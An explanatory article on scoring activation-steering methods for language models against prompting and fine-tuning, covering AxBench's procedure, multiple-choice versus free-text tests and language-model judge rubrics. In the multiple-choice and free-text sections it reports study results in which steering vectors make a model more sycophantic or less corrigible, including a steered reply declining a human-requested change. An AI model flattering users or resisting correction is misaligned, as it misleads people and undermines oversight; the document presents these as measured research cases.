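# How steering methods for language models are scored against prompting and fine-tuning

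## What a fair comparison of steering with prompting has to measure

Steering is a way of controlling a language model by altering its internal activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Researchers use it to bring out or suppress a chosen topic, style or behaviour, called the target concept. The more familiar ways to do this are to write an instruction into the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Steering usually takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, and its strength can be adjusted directly, unlike a prompt's, so it would be a useful alternative if it worked as well. Whether it does depends a good deal on how a study scores the methods.

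### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and the vectors of earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

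Activations are the intermediate numbers in this computation. Every layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this vector holds 1,600 numbers for each token. Because the layers add to the stream, a vector that a researcher inserts halfway through the model remains available to every later layer.

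An inserted vector has a predictable effect only if some direction in this space corresponds to the concept. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews the evidence and finds that such directions exist, at least approximately, for some concepts, including sentiment and refusal. Braun calls the stronger claim, that all concepts work this way, almost certainly false. A test on a handful of concepts can therefore overstate or understate how well steering works in general.

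To find a direction, researchers compare activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. One pair of words gives a noisy result, so later work averages over many examples. The usual recipe is the difference in means:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

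Here $H^+$ holds the activations at one layer for texts that express the concept, and $H^-$ those for texts that do not. Whatever the two sets share on average cancels, leaving the steering vector $w$. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) paired texts that differ in a single token so that as much as possible would cancel. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end changes.

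During generation, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At zero the model behaves as usual, larger values push harder towards the concept, and negative values push away from it. Many newer methods are more elaborate, but the same two steps are still in use, for instance in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026).

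### The rival methods

The prompting baseline is the same model without steering, instructed in its prompt to express the target concept. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on example responses and can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes fewer computing resources. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) also trains on examples, but learns an edit to the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite activations as a mixture of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, label them in words, and steer by adding the feature whose label fits the concept to the activations.

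The line between steering and fine-tuning is not quite settled. LoReFT, a low-rank form of ReFT, changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone, so it counts as steering under the definition above. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, lists LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a steering method. To interpret a claim that fine-tuning beats steering, or the reverse, a reader needs to know which group included LoReFT.

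Prompting needs the same care, because prompts vary in quality. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, with instructions to include the concept even where it seems out of place. Yang and colleagues compared such prompts with a fixed instruction that had the concept filled in. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the custom prompts raised the concept rating by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.77 for the fixed instruction. They also lowered relevance to the user's instruction by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.30. Testing steering against only the fixed instruction therefore overstates how well it compares with prompting.

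Prompting, like steering, affects a model's output through its activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) analyse it as a form of steering in *Steer Like the LLM*. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. The two methods can also be combined, though a combined result doesn't show which is better alone. In one test by Panickssery and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave an average probability of 0.57 to answers that accept correction by humans. A system prompt raised this to 0.79, a steering vector raised it to 0.83, and both together raised it to 0.93.

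### Why one number is not enough

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a steered version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet for a day. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning that feature up made the model mention the bridge in most of its answers, even when it wasn't relevant. For example, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

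The demonstration clearly showed that steering had changed the output, but judging how good such an answer is is harder. Suppose the instruction is "explain how a bicycle works" and the target concept is "Golden Gate Bridge". The table shows three invented outputs, with the ratings a strict reader might give them on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Output | Concept score | Instruction relevance | Fluency |
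|---|---|---|---|
| "Your feet push the pedals, and the chain carries that push to the rear wheel." | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge the Golden Gate Bridge Golden Gate the Bridge Golden Gate" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Your feet push the pedals, and the chain carries that push to the rear wheel. On the climb to the Golden Gate Bridge, a low gear makes each turn easier." | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first output is what a model writes when the steering is too weak to matter. It is a good answer that scores low only on concept, which rates how clearly the target concept appears. The second output is typical of steering that is too strong. It would rank first by a count of the word "bridge", and might also rank first by concept score alone. But it scores low on instruction relevance, which rates how well the response still addresses the request, and on fluency, which rates how natural the text is regardless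 of its content.

Relevance and fluency need separate scores. The loop fails on both, but a well-written paragraph about the bridge's towers and cables, with no bicycle in it, fails only on relevance. Wu and colleagues report a real example, in which they instructed a model to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. At a steering strength of 0.2, the model explained natural selection by comparing it with a playground, and the concept score was 0. At 1.2, it wrote readable sentences about sunshine, picnics and laughter but no longer mentioned natural selection.

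The fluency rating is needed because, as Wu and colleagues warn, a model can string together fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a human reader. Fragments about chains, pedals and suspension cables, for example, would score well on the other two ratings.

Wu and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking a language model judge for one overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction, so the first bicycle answer would have passed. Other studies use fewer criteria. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) counts an output as a success if it expresses the target and stays readable, without repetition or malformed text. This rule would reject the first two bicycle answers but accept the fluent paragraph about the bridge.

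A response can get three good ratings even if the steering vector behind it has made the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a harmful request. Yang and colleagues therefore add tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. A fair comparison also has to test both putting a concept into a text and keeping one out, because a ranking for one task does not carry over to the other. According to *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), prompting and supervised fine-tuning beat steering at putting a concept in but fail at keeping one out.

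### The scoring procedure

The first tests of steering were small. Turner and colleagues checked whether completions contained wedding-related words, and Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours with 50 held-out multiple-choice questions each. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's earlier experiments, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge, as qualitative. In 2025, AxBench moved the field to open-vocabulary testing, in which the target can be anything that a short description can express and the model writes long answers to ordinary instructions. Prompting performed best in its tests. AxBench's six-step procedure has become a common template.

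1. Choose concepts and instructions. Wu and colleagues took 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. The descriptions came from the labels of published SAE features, so that the SAE method had a feature for every concept. They range from "biographical information about a person" to elements of C++ syntax. For each concept the researchers drew 10 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests.
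2. Generate responses at several strengths. The steered model answers every instruction at each of 14 strengths, in at most 128 tokens. That makes 140 responses per concept, or 70,000 for one method at one layer.
3. Rate each response. A language-model judge gives separate ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, each 0, 1 or 2.
4. Combine the ratings. The overall steering score of a response is the harmonic mean of the three, a kind of average that drops to zero when any one of them is zero.
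5. Pick a strength. For each concept, five of the instructions serve to find the strength with the best overall score. The other five supply the score that counts, so a strength cannot win merely by suiting the instructions that selected it.
6. Compare the methods. Each method's result is its average over the held-out responses for all concepts. Of the 70,000 responses, 2,500 enter it.

The methods should also start from the same data. In AxBench, the training set for a concept has 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not, but not every method can use both halves, and fine-tuning trains only on the first. Full fine-tuning also took so much compute that Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 of the 500 concepts, which makes its average less certain than the others.

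Steps 2 and 5 apply to steering vectors, whose strength a researcher can increase by any amount, but not to prompts, which have no such setting. Wu and colleagues therefore scored prompted and fine-tuned models on a single generation, with no choice of strength, and kept the number of scored responses equal across methods.

Steering is tried at 14 strengths for each concept and only the best result counts, while prompting gets one attempt, which favours steering. But a score at one strength doesn't measure how well the strength can be adjusted, which is a large part of steering's appeal. Someone who wants a bicycle lesson with only a slight hint of San Francisco can try a lower strength. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* describes the control that prompting offers as coarse-grained. A user can write "mention the Golden Gate Bridge once, in passing", and a study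 could test a series of such prompts, from mild to insistent. But these prompts have no numerical scale, and there may not be a prompt for every level in between.

Yang and colleagues respond by including every steering strength in the comparison. On a plot of concept score against side effects, a steering method is a curve and a prompt is a single point. Steering clearly beats the prompt only if, at some strength, it does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

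## Multiple-choice scores and free-form answers

Researchers test steering either by having the model choose between two given answers or by having it write its own. Early in 2026, Braun described multiple choice as the predominant test and free text as understudied. But a few months later, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, called rated free text the standard setting. The choice of format matters because the same steering vector can pass one test and fail the other.

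### The probability of the matching option

One widely used set of questions tests corrigibility, a model's willingness to let humans correct or change it. A typical question describes a plan to reprogram the model to speak more formally, and the model chooses whether to authorise the change. Option A (yes) is the corrigible answer, and option B (no) is the opposite.

The researcher runs the model up to the point where it would write the letter and reads off the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives the metric for one question as

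$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

where $z^+$ is the logit of the matching option and $z^-$ that of the opposed option. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so $\pi$ is the matching option's share of the probability that falls on the two letters. The effect of steering is the average of $\pi$ over all questions with steering, minus the average without it.

Suppose the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.50 to B and 0.20 to all other tokens. Then $\pi$ is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, $\pi$ rises to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The probability of writing neither letter has doubled, but $\pi$ does not reflect this. A badly damaged model that gave 0.003 to A and 0.001 to B would also score 0.75, although it would almost never answer with either letter.

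Some studies instead report the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the example, this log ratio rises from −0.51 to 1.10, a change of 1.61. Others report accuracy, the share of questions on which the matching letter is more probable. Accuracy doesn't change when the probabilities shift but the same letter remains more probable.

### Taking the options away

Panickssery and colleagues turned most of their multiple-choice questions into free-form ones by removing the options. GPT-4 then rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. They concluded that their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), works in both formats, but the two scores did not always move together for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the option matching the behaviour from 0.64 to 0.91 and the free-form rating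 from 2.82 to 4.70. The refusal vector raised the probability from 0.74 to 0.89 but left the rating unchanged at 4.62. The vector for sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, lowered the probability from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the rating from 0.58 to 1.26.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made answer format a central issue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They argue that a steering evaluation should use open-ended generation, account for the model's confidence in the tokens it produces, allow comparison across behaviours, and include an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

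To support the first point, they asked the same Llama 2 model the question about formal speech, with a system prompt telling it never to let a human change it. When the question included the answer options, the steered model chose A and accepted the change. Without the options, the same vector at the same strength produced a reply that the model could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

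This is one sampled reply to one question, under a prompt written to oppose the vector. Panickssery and colleagues published an example with the same question and strength, but no opposing prompt listed, in which the model authorised the change. Given that example and the higher average rating in their study, the contrast is good evidence that the format can change a result, but poor evidence that corrigibility steering generally fails in free text.

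Pres and colleagues illustrate the second property with a model steered towards short-term rewards. They asked it whether it would rather have a new car now or a better one in a year, and it wrote that it would wait. But at the word that decided the answer, it gave "latter", the choice to wait, and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each. None of the unsteered model's ten most likely words there favoured the short term. A judge who read only the reply would have missed this change.

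Pres and colleagues then propose a test that falls between the two formats. GPT-4 writes one continuation that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it, and the researchers measure how steering changes the likelihood of each. The results for corrigibility were mixed. On the quarter of examples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, steering lowered the likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.04 on a normalised scale, but also lowered that of the matching ones by 0.01. The test covers whole sentences, but the steered model didn't write them, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may not be typical of Llama.

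### Do the formats rank methods alike?

A steering vector might have less effect on free-form answers than on multiple-choice answers without changing which method is best. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four ways of computing a vector on seven behaviours. CAA subtracts the mean activation for examples that oppose the behaviour from the mean for examples that match it. A second method uses the direction along which the activations vary most, and a third uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a classifier to distinguish matching from opposed examples and uses its learned weights as the vector.

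In multiple choice, CAA came first on all seven behaviours. In free text, it came first on four and second to ITI on the other three, so Im and Li conclude that their findings generalise. The free-text score is GPT-4's rating with the vector added minus its rating with the vector subtracted. Although the rankings are similar, ITI has the higher average free-text score across the seven behaviours (1.65 to CAA's 1.09), helped by its large lead on corrigibility (7.58 to 2.28).

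The two tests also used different steering strengths and different vectors. For multiple choice, Im and Li chose the best of six strengths for each method. For free text, they used strengths of 1 and −1 for every method, so methods that yield longer vectors steered the model more strongly. They also computed new vectors from written answers for the free-text test. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a vector built from answer letters will work in free text.

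### How a vector can act on the letter

A steering vector can raise the score of the right option without changing the model's behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026) shows this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef.

The researchers built a vector from "taboo" to "expected" by subtracting the activations for contexts like the engineer's from those for contexts like the chef's. They took both sets of activations just before the answer, and every prompt listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. The two sets therefore differ both in whether they represent the behaviour as acceptable and in which letter they make more likely to come next. The subtraction keeps both differences. Adding the vector then makes C more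 likely, and as long as C stands for "expected", the score rises whichever difference is responsible.

To test whether the vector acts on the answers' meanings or on their letters, the researchers kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that acts on meaning should raise A relative to B. One that acts on letters should still raise C relative to A.

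They ran this test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any disturbance of the activations can shift the scores, so they also measured the average effect of adding five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and subtracted it from each result. Under the original assignment, the steering effect was 4.63 on the log-ratio scale. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", the effect was 3.00 on the letters and −0.33 on the labels.

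Two further experiments traced the effect to the answer format. When the researchers took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98.3%. They also split the original vector into a part lying in the directions that most directly change the model's preference between letters and a remainder. The letter part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect by itself, while the remainder produced 1.0%.

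The effect of some vectors follows the labels more than the letters. In a larger test that also varied the answer symbols and the order of the options, this happened in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people rate as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the labels under all five reassignments, although the researchers steered at different layers and strengths in that test.

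Varying the letters while building the vector can reduce the problem. When the researchers averaged vectors from all six assignments, the pull towards the original letters shrank in every model. The gain under the original assignment also fell, from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that most of the gain came from the letters.

The CAA question sets already include a version of this safeguard, since the matching answer is equally likely to be A or B, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes of the five sets it used. Accordingly, when *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested the published hallucination and refusal vectors with the answer letters swapped, the effects stayed at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size. The multiple-choice gains from these two vectors therefore don't come just from a preference for one letter.

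### The same vectors in free text

The researchers tested whether those gains also appear in free-form answers. They applied the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and collected 918 answers. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each rated every answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers used the median rating as the answer's score.

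To check the judges' scores, two people rated 180 of the answers without knowing the model or the steering strength. They differed by three points or more on 17 answers, and one of the study's authors, who also didn't know the model or the strength, settled those scores. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores.

The table shows how much steering changed each score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Multiple-choice scores are log ratios and free-text scores are ratings, so only the direction of the changes can be compared.

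| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 7B | Multiple choice, 13B | Free text, 7B | Free text, 13B | Free text, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 [2.26, 3.38] | 3.81 [2.86, 4.84] | 0.29 [−0.65, 1.24] | 2.72 [1.66, 3.82] | 1.60 [0.84, 2.44] |
| Refusal | 2.80 [2.03, 3.56] | 3.76 [2.90, 4.70] | −0.36 [−0.96, 0.04] | 0.10 [−0.16, 0.44] | −0.13 [−0.54, 0.18] |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 [−1.17, 0.58] | −0.66 [−1.25, −0.08] | 1.74 [1.00, 2.55] | 0.49 [−0.04, 1.13] | 1.11 [0.57, 1.75] |

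The two formats differ most on refusal. Steering raised the log-odds of the refusing option by 3.76, which multiplies its odds by about 43, but it did not increase refusals in the free-form answers. On the multiple-choice test, steering for sycophancy had no effect or the opposite of the intended one, but it made the free-form answers clearly more sycophantic. The formats agree on hallucination, though most of the free-form effect comes from the larger model. The scores from any one of the three judges lead to the same conclusions about the averages.

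The steering strength was 1 in multiple choice and 2 in either direction in free text. This cannot fully explain why the results differed between formats, because refusal did not rise in free text even at the higher strength, and Panickssery and colleagues found the same pattern for refusal and sycophancy in the 7B model at a strength of 1 in both formats. Raj, using newer models and a different judge, also found that sycophancy steering carried over to free text more cleanly than refusal or hallucination steering.

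Since swapping the letters left the refusal effect intact, the gap must have another cause. One plausible cause is that a multiple-choice prompt already contains both answers, so the vector only has to shift the model's preference between them. In free text, the model has to produce the refusal itself and sustain it over many tokens. Hundia and colleagues similarly say that multiple choice is simpler because it has a small set of fixed answers, a single token to read and no drift.

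### Matching the format to the claim

A multiple-choice score can show that steering changes the relative probability of two stated answers. It requires no judge and can detect changes too small to alter the generated text. To attribute the change to the targeted behaviour, researchers also have to switch which letter labels each answer and compare the steering vector with random vectors of equal length. Even with these controls, the score is not evidence of what the model will write in a free-form answer.

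Comparisons with prompting usually concern what a model writes, and rated free text is the direct evidence for that. But the ratings depend on the judge, and they can also miss a vector's effect. In Im and Li's test, answers under ITI received the maximum refusal rating of 10 whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. The resulting score of zero could mean that the vector did nothing or that the scale had no room to show an increase.

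Some findings hold in both formats. Hundia and colleagues tested a shortcut for choosing which layer to steer, which ranks layers by how well the activations of matching and opposed examples separate along the steering vector. Trying only the top three of 22 layers recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement in multiple choice, and 90 to 100% in free text, depending on how they built the vector. They also tried to tell from an answer's activations whether steering had worked. This was almost perfectly reliable for three of the five behaviours in multiple choice, but inconsistent in free text.

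Studies can also use one format to check the other. *Don't Lose Focus* bases its main results on free-form answers scored by a judge, but it also uses a two-option version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper's new method came second on both models in the two-option test, and judge bias can't explain that result because the test doesn't use a judge.

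## How language-model judges rate steered text

Free-form answers have to be read to be scored, because they have no answer-letter probabilities to check as multiple-choice answers do. AxBench produces too many answers for people to read, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate them using written instructions that several later studies have reused or adapted.

### Three calls for each response

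The judge rates each response in three separate calls. Each call contains only a rubric, which explains what to rate and what to ignore, and the material needed to apply it.

| Rating | What the judge sees | What it should ignore | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Concept description and response | Grammar, logical coherence | Absent | Minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally incorporated |
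| Instruction relevance | Instruction and response | Grammar, coherence, informativeness | Unrelated | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | Response only | Completeness, relevance, informativeness, fit with any wider context | Highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

The relevance rubric measures only whether the response is on the same topic as the instruction, not whether it follows the instruction. The concept rubric is slightly inconsistent, since the judge must disregard coherence but give the top rating only to responses that incorporate the concept naturally.

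In each call, the judge writes a short explanation before it gives a number. This order lets the judge base its rating on the explanation instead of justifying a rating it has already given. Wu and colleagues found that explaining first worked significantly better than giving only a number, though they don't report the size of the difference.

The ratings also vary somewhat by chance. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. The AxBench judge ran at the default of 1.0, so the same response could get a 1 on one call and a 2 on the next. These differences largely cancel out across the 2,500 responses behind a method's final score, but they matter more when ratings of only five responses decide which steering strength to use for a concept.

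The steered models also ran at a temperature of 1.0 and without a repetition penalty. Many earlier steering studies used this penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Wu and colleagues consider that unfair because it doesn't resemble ordinary use. The penalty can also hide damage from steering, since it suppresses the repetitive loops that should lower a fluency rating.

Responses stop after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so many end mid-sentence. The rubrics therefore use the term "sentence fragment" for the text, and the fluency rubric includes an instruction to disregard completeness. The judge may not always follow this instruction. The published response that compares natural selection with a playground is readable but breaks off just after the number of a list item, and its fluency rating is only 1.

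Later rubrics are more explicit about truncation. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrote the AxBench rubrics for complete responses and added a note that stopping mid-sentence is not a defect. But however the rubric is worded, a 128-token test will miss a steered model's repetition if it starts at token 200.

### Why three calls instead of one

A single call would be cheaper, but when Wu and colleagues tried it, a good answer made up for a missing concept in the rating. Separate calls prevent this because the concept judge's prompt omits the instruction, so its score can't reflect how well the response follows it. The fluency judge's prompt omits the concept, which keeps that judge from rating an odd sentence more leniently as an attempt to mention it.

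*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied the same principle to human raters, who first saw only the response and rated its fluency. They then saw the instruction and rated the response's relevance, and finally saw the concept and rated the response for it. They could not go back, so learning the concept couldn't change their fluency ratings.

Rating each response in three separate calls has two drawbacks. It takes 210,000 calls to rate the 70,000 responses for one method at one layer. Also, because no call includes both the concept and the instruction, the ratings don't measure whether the concept is related to the answer. A response that explains bicycles in one paragraph and describes the Golden Gate Bridge in the next could get full marks on all three ratings.

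Separate ratings also make sense only if a response can score well on all of them at once, which is hardly possible for some concepts in AxBench. If the target is a punctuation mark, a strongly steered response may consist largely of that mark, which also looks like damaged text. The human study therefore left out such concepts, along with function words.

Keeping the ratings separate lets researchers use them for different purposes. *Steerable by Design* (2026) treats the concept rating as the result and the other two as measures of what steering makes worse. When it tests attacks that try to remove a concept from a model's replies, it reports concept and fluency separately to show how much quality an attacker must sacrifice. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a re-evaluation of sparse autoencoders, uses only the concept rating to check whether a feature's label is right. A combined score would be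 misleading there because it also depends on how well the model writes and follows instructions.

### Applying the rubrics

Suppose the instruction is "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" and the target concept is "sailing". A strict reader of the AxBench rubrics might give the ratings below to four invented responses.

| Response | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blot the stain harbour, then salt the mast and rinse with cold keel tablecloth sail." | 1 | 2 | 0 |
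| "Sailors took wine on long voyages and stored the barrels low in the hull to steady the ship." | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Do what ships' cooks do under sail: rub candle wax into the stain, then iron it on the highest heat." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Blot the wine with a cloth, cover it with salt and rinse with cold water. After that, it's plain sailing." | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first response is nonsense, but it counts as relevant because it is about cleaning a stained tablecloth and grammar doesn't matter under the relevance rubric. It fails only on fluency. The second response shares the word "wine" with the instruction but has nothing to do with stains, so it is only indirectly relevant.

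The third response gets full marks even though its advice would ruin the tablecloth. None of the three rubrics measures whether a response is true or useful, or whether it meets specific requirements, such as a request for exactly three steps. Yang and colleagues keep the relevance rating but also run IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

The fourth response is the borderline case because "plain sailing" is an idiom and the sentence isn't about boats. The rubric allows a judge to give it either a 1, because the concept is minimally present, or a 0, because it isn't present at all.

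*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, has a rule for words with more than one meaning. A word used in its intended sense scores 2, and a word used in another sense scores 1. For animals, "The eagle circled above the mountain" scores 2, while a sentence about buying a used Jaguar scores 1. The rule makes ratings more predictable, but the researchers had to write a separate rubric for each of their six concepts, which would be impractical for the 500 concepts in AxBench.

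MAxBench's other two rubrics also define scores differently from AxBench's. A 2 for relevance requires the response to at least plausibly begin the requested task, so the response about wine barrels would probably lose its remaining point. A 2 for fluency allows minor typos, while in AxBench it requires nearly perfect text. A response with a garbled opening gets a 0 for fluency even if the rest reads well. This rule suits the researchers' steering method, which is strongest at the start of a response and fades as the model writes. Fluency scores from two studies may therefore not be directly comparable, even if both use a scale from 0 to 2.

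### Finer scales and fewer ratings

Each of the three levels is easy to define but covers a wide range of responses. Wu and colleagues publish three other responses to the same task, explaining natural selection with positive sentiment. A prompted model compared evolution to a sculptor and then explained it with birds' beaks. A model steered with a sparse autoencoder described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. A model steered with a learned vector wrote about birds in a meadow at sunset. All three got a 1 for concept and a 2 for fluency, and only the relevance score distinguished the first from the others.

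Studies of character traits often use a scale from 0 to 100 instead. Heyman and Vandeputte rate trait expression and coherence on a 2025 dataset called Persona Vectors, and plot one against the other as steering gets stronger. A fine scale helps because a small increase in strength may change a response noticeably without moving it from one of three levels to the next. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards the high and low ends of five personality traits, at four strengths from −1 to 2. Ratings from 0 to 100 rose steadily with strength, but some traits were already so pronounced that stronger steering had little room to raise them.

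A fine scale is also necessary when the aim is to produce a specific amount of a trait. *Persona Dosing* (2026) sets target levels and measures how far the rated levels are from those targets. With only three possible ratings, the rating of a single response could not show whether the model had hit a target of 40%.

The individual points on a 100-point scale have no fixed meaning. A rubric can describe what separates a 1 from a 2 on a short scale, but hardly what separates a 63 from a 64, so judges may use the scale differently. *Persona Dosing* had three additional judges compare its method with contrastive activation addition. All three rated the new method's responses as more coherent, but the average lead ranged from 11.7 to 16.1 points depending on the judge, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Unsteered text doesn't necessarily score 100 either. In Heyman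 and Vandeputte's tests, unsteered models had average coherence ratings between 89 and 97, and a steered model's rating means little without that baseline.

Scales from 0 to 10 or from 1 to 5 compromise between detail and clear definitions. A scale's lowest number also affects the overall score. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its ratings, so a response without the concept scores zero overall, but it would get partial credit if the scale started at 1.

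Some studies omit one of the ratings. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) rates concept and fluency but not relevance, because its models were not trained to follow instructions and a relevance rating would partly measure a skill they lack even without steering. But without that rating, the test can't distinguish a response that works the concept into the original subject from one that abandons the subject.

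A judge could also choose the better of two responses. This might separate responses that would both get a 2, but it would not show whether either was good. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of methods. Comparing every pair of the 12 methods in AxBench's steering test would take 66 comparisons per instruction.

AxBench calculates win rates from the judge's ratings. For each concept, the method with the higher overall score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. Difference in means has a 58.7% win rate against sparse autoencoders. Win rates don't reflect the size of each win, so they can make methods look closer than they are. Prompting and LoReFT have similar win rates against sparse autoencoders (94.5% and 89.0%), but their average scores are further apart (0.894 and 0.741).

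### Many animals or only one

All of these schemes rate responses one at a time. Suppose a researcher uses a steering vector to make a model write about animals, and every response mentions a dog. Each response can get full marks, even though the vector makes the model write about dogs rather than animals in general. A judge can detect this only by rating the whole set of responses together.

Appapogu and colleagues therefore added a diversity score. They use one of ten methods to find a region of activation space that represents a concept. Then they draw 30 random points from the region for each of five instructions and steer the model with each point, which yields 150 responses. A language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, lists every animal in the responses and assigns each one to one of six categories, such as mammals or birds, or to "other".

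The score measures how evenly the mentions are spread, using Shannon entropy:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_{u} p(u)\,\log p(u)}{\log Z}$$

Here $p(u)$ is the share of all mentions that belong to animal $u$. $D$ is 0 if every mention is of the same animal, and it rises as the mentions spread over more animals. Dividing by $\log Z$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. For animals, $Z$ is 150, the number of responses, because no complete list of animals exists. For days of the week, $Z$ is 7. The researchers repeat the calculation for categories, with $Z$ equal to the number of categories, and add the two results. For days and years, which have no categories, they double the first result. The diversity score therefore runs from 0 to 2, like the other ratings.

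The table applies the formula to four invented sets of 150 responses.

| Animals mentioned | Animal diversity | Category diversity | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in every response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog, a cat or a horse, equally often | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 30 animals equally often, five from each of the six named categories | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.60 |
| 18 animals once each, three from each named category, and no animal in the other 132 responses | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

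The last row shows that a vector that rarely works can score almost as well on diversity as one that always does, because the formula uses only the mentions. In the real results, the learned vector ReFT-r1 likewise got a concept score of only 0.34 but a diversity score of 1.14 on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The diversity score is therefore informative only alongside the concept score, and the benchmark combines it with the other three ratings.

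Measuring diversity changed how the researchers steered. The usual method adds a vector to the activation, but this often made the model return to the same few animals or countries. They replaced it with

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$$

where $s$ is the randomly drawn point. This moves the activation part of the way towards $s$ instead of pushing it in a fixed direction.

The benchmark's main finding is that regions with several dimensions represent such concepts better than a single direction does. Across the four models tested, a multidimensional version of difference in means scored 0.27 to 1.01 points higher than the single-direction version on concept, but only 0.07 to 0.16 points higher on diversity. This suggests that the larger region mainly helped the model mention the concept at all, and did less to make the text more diverse.

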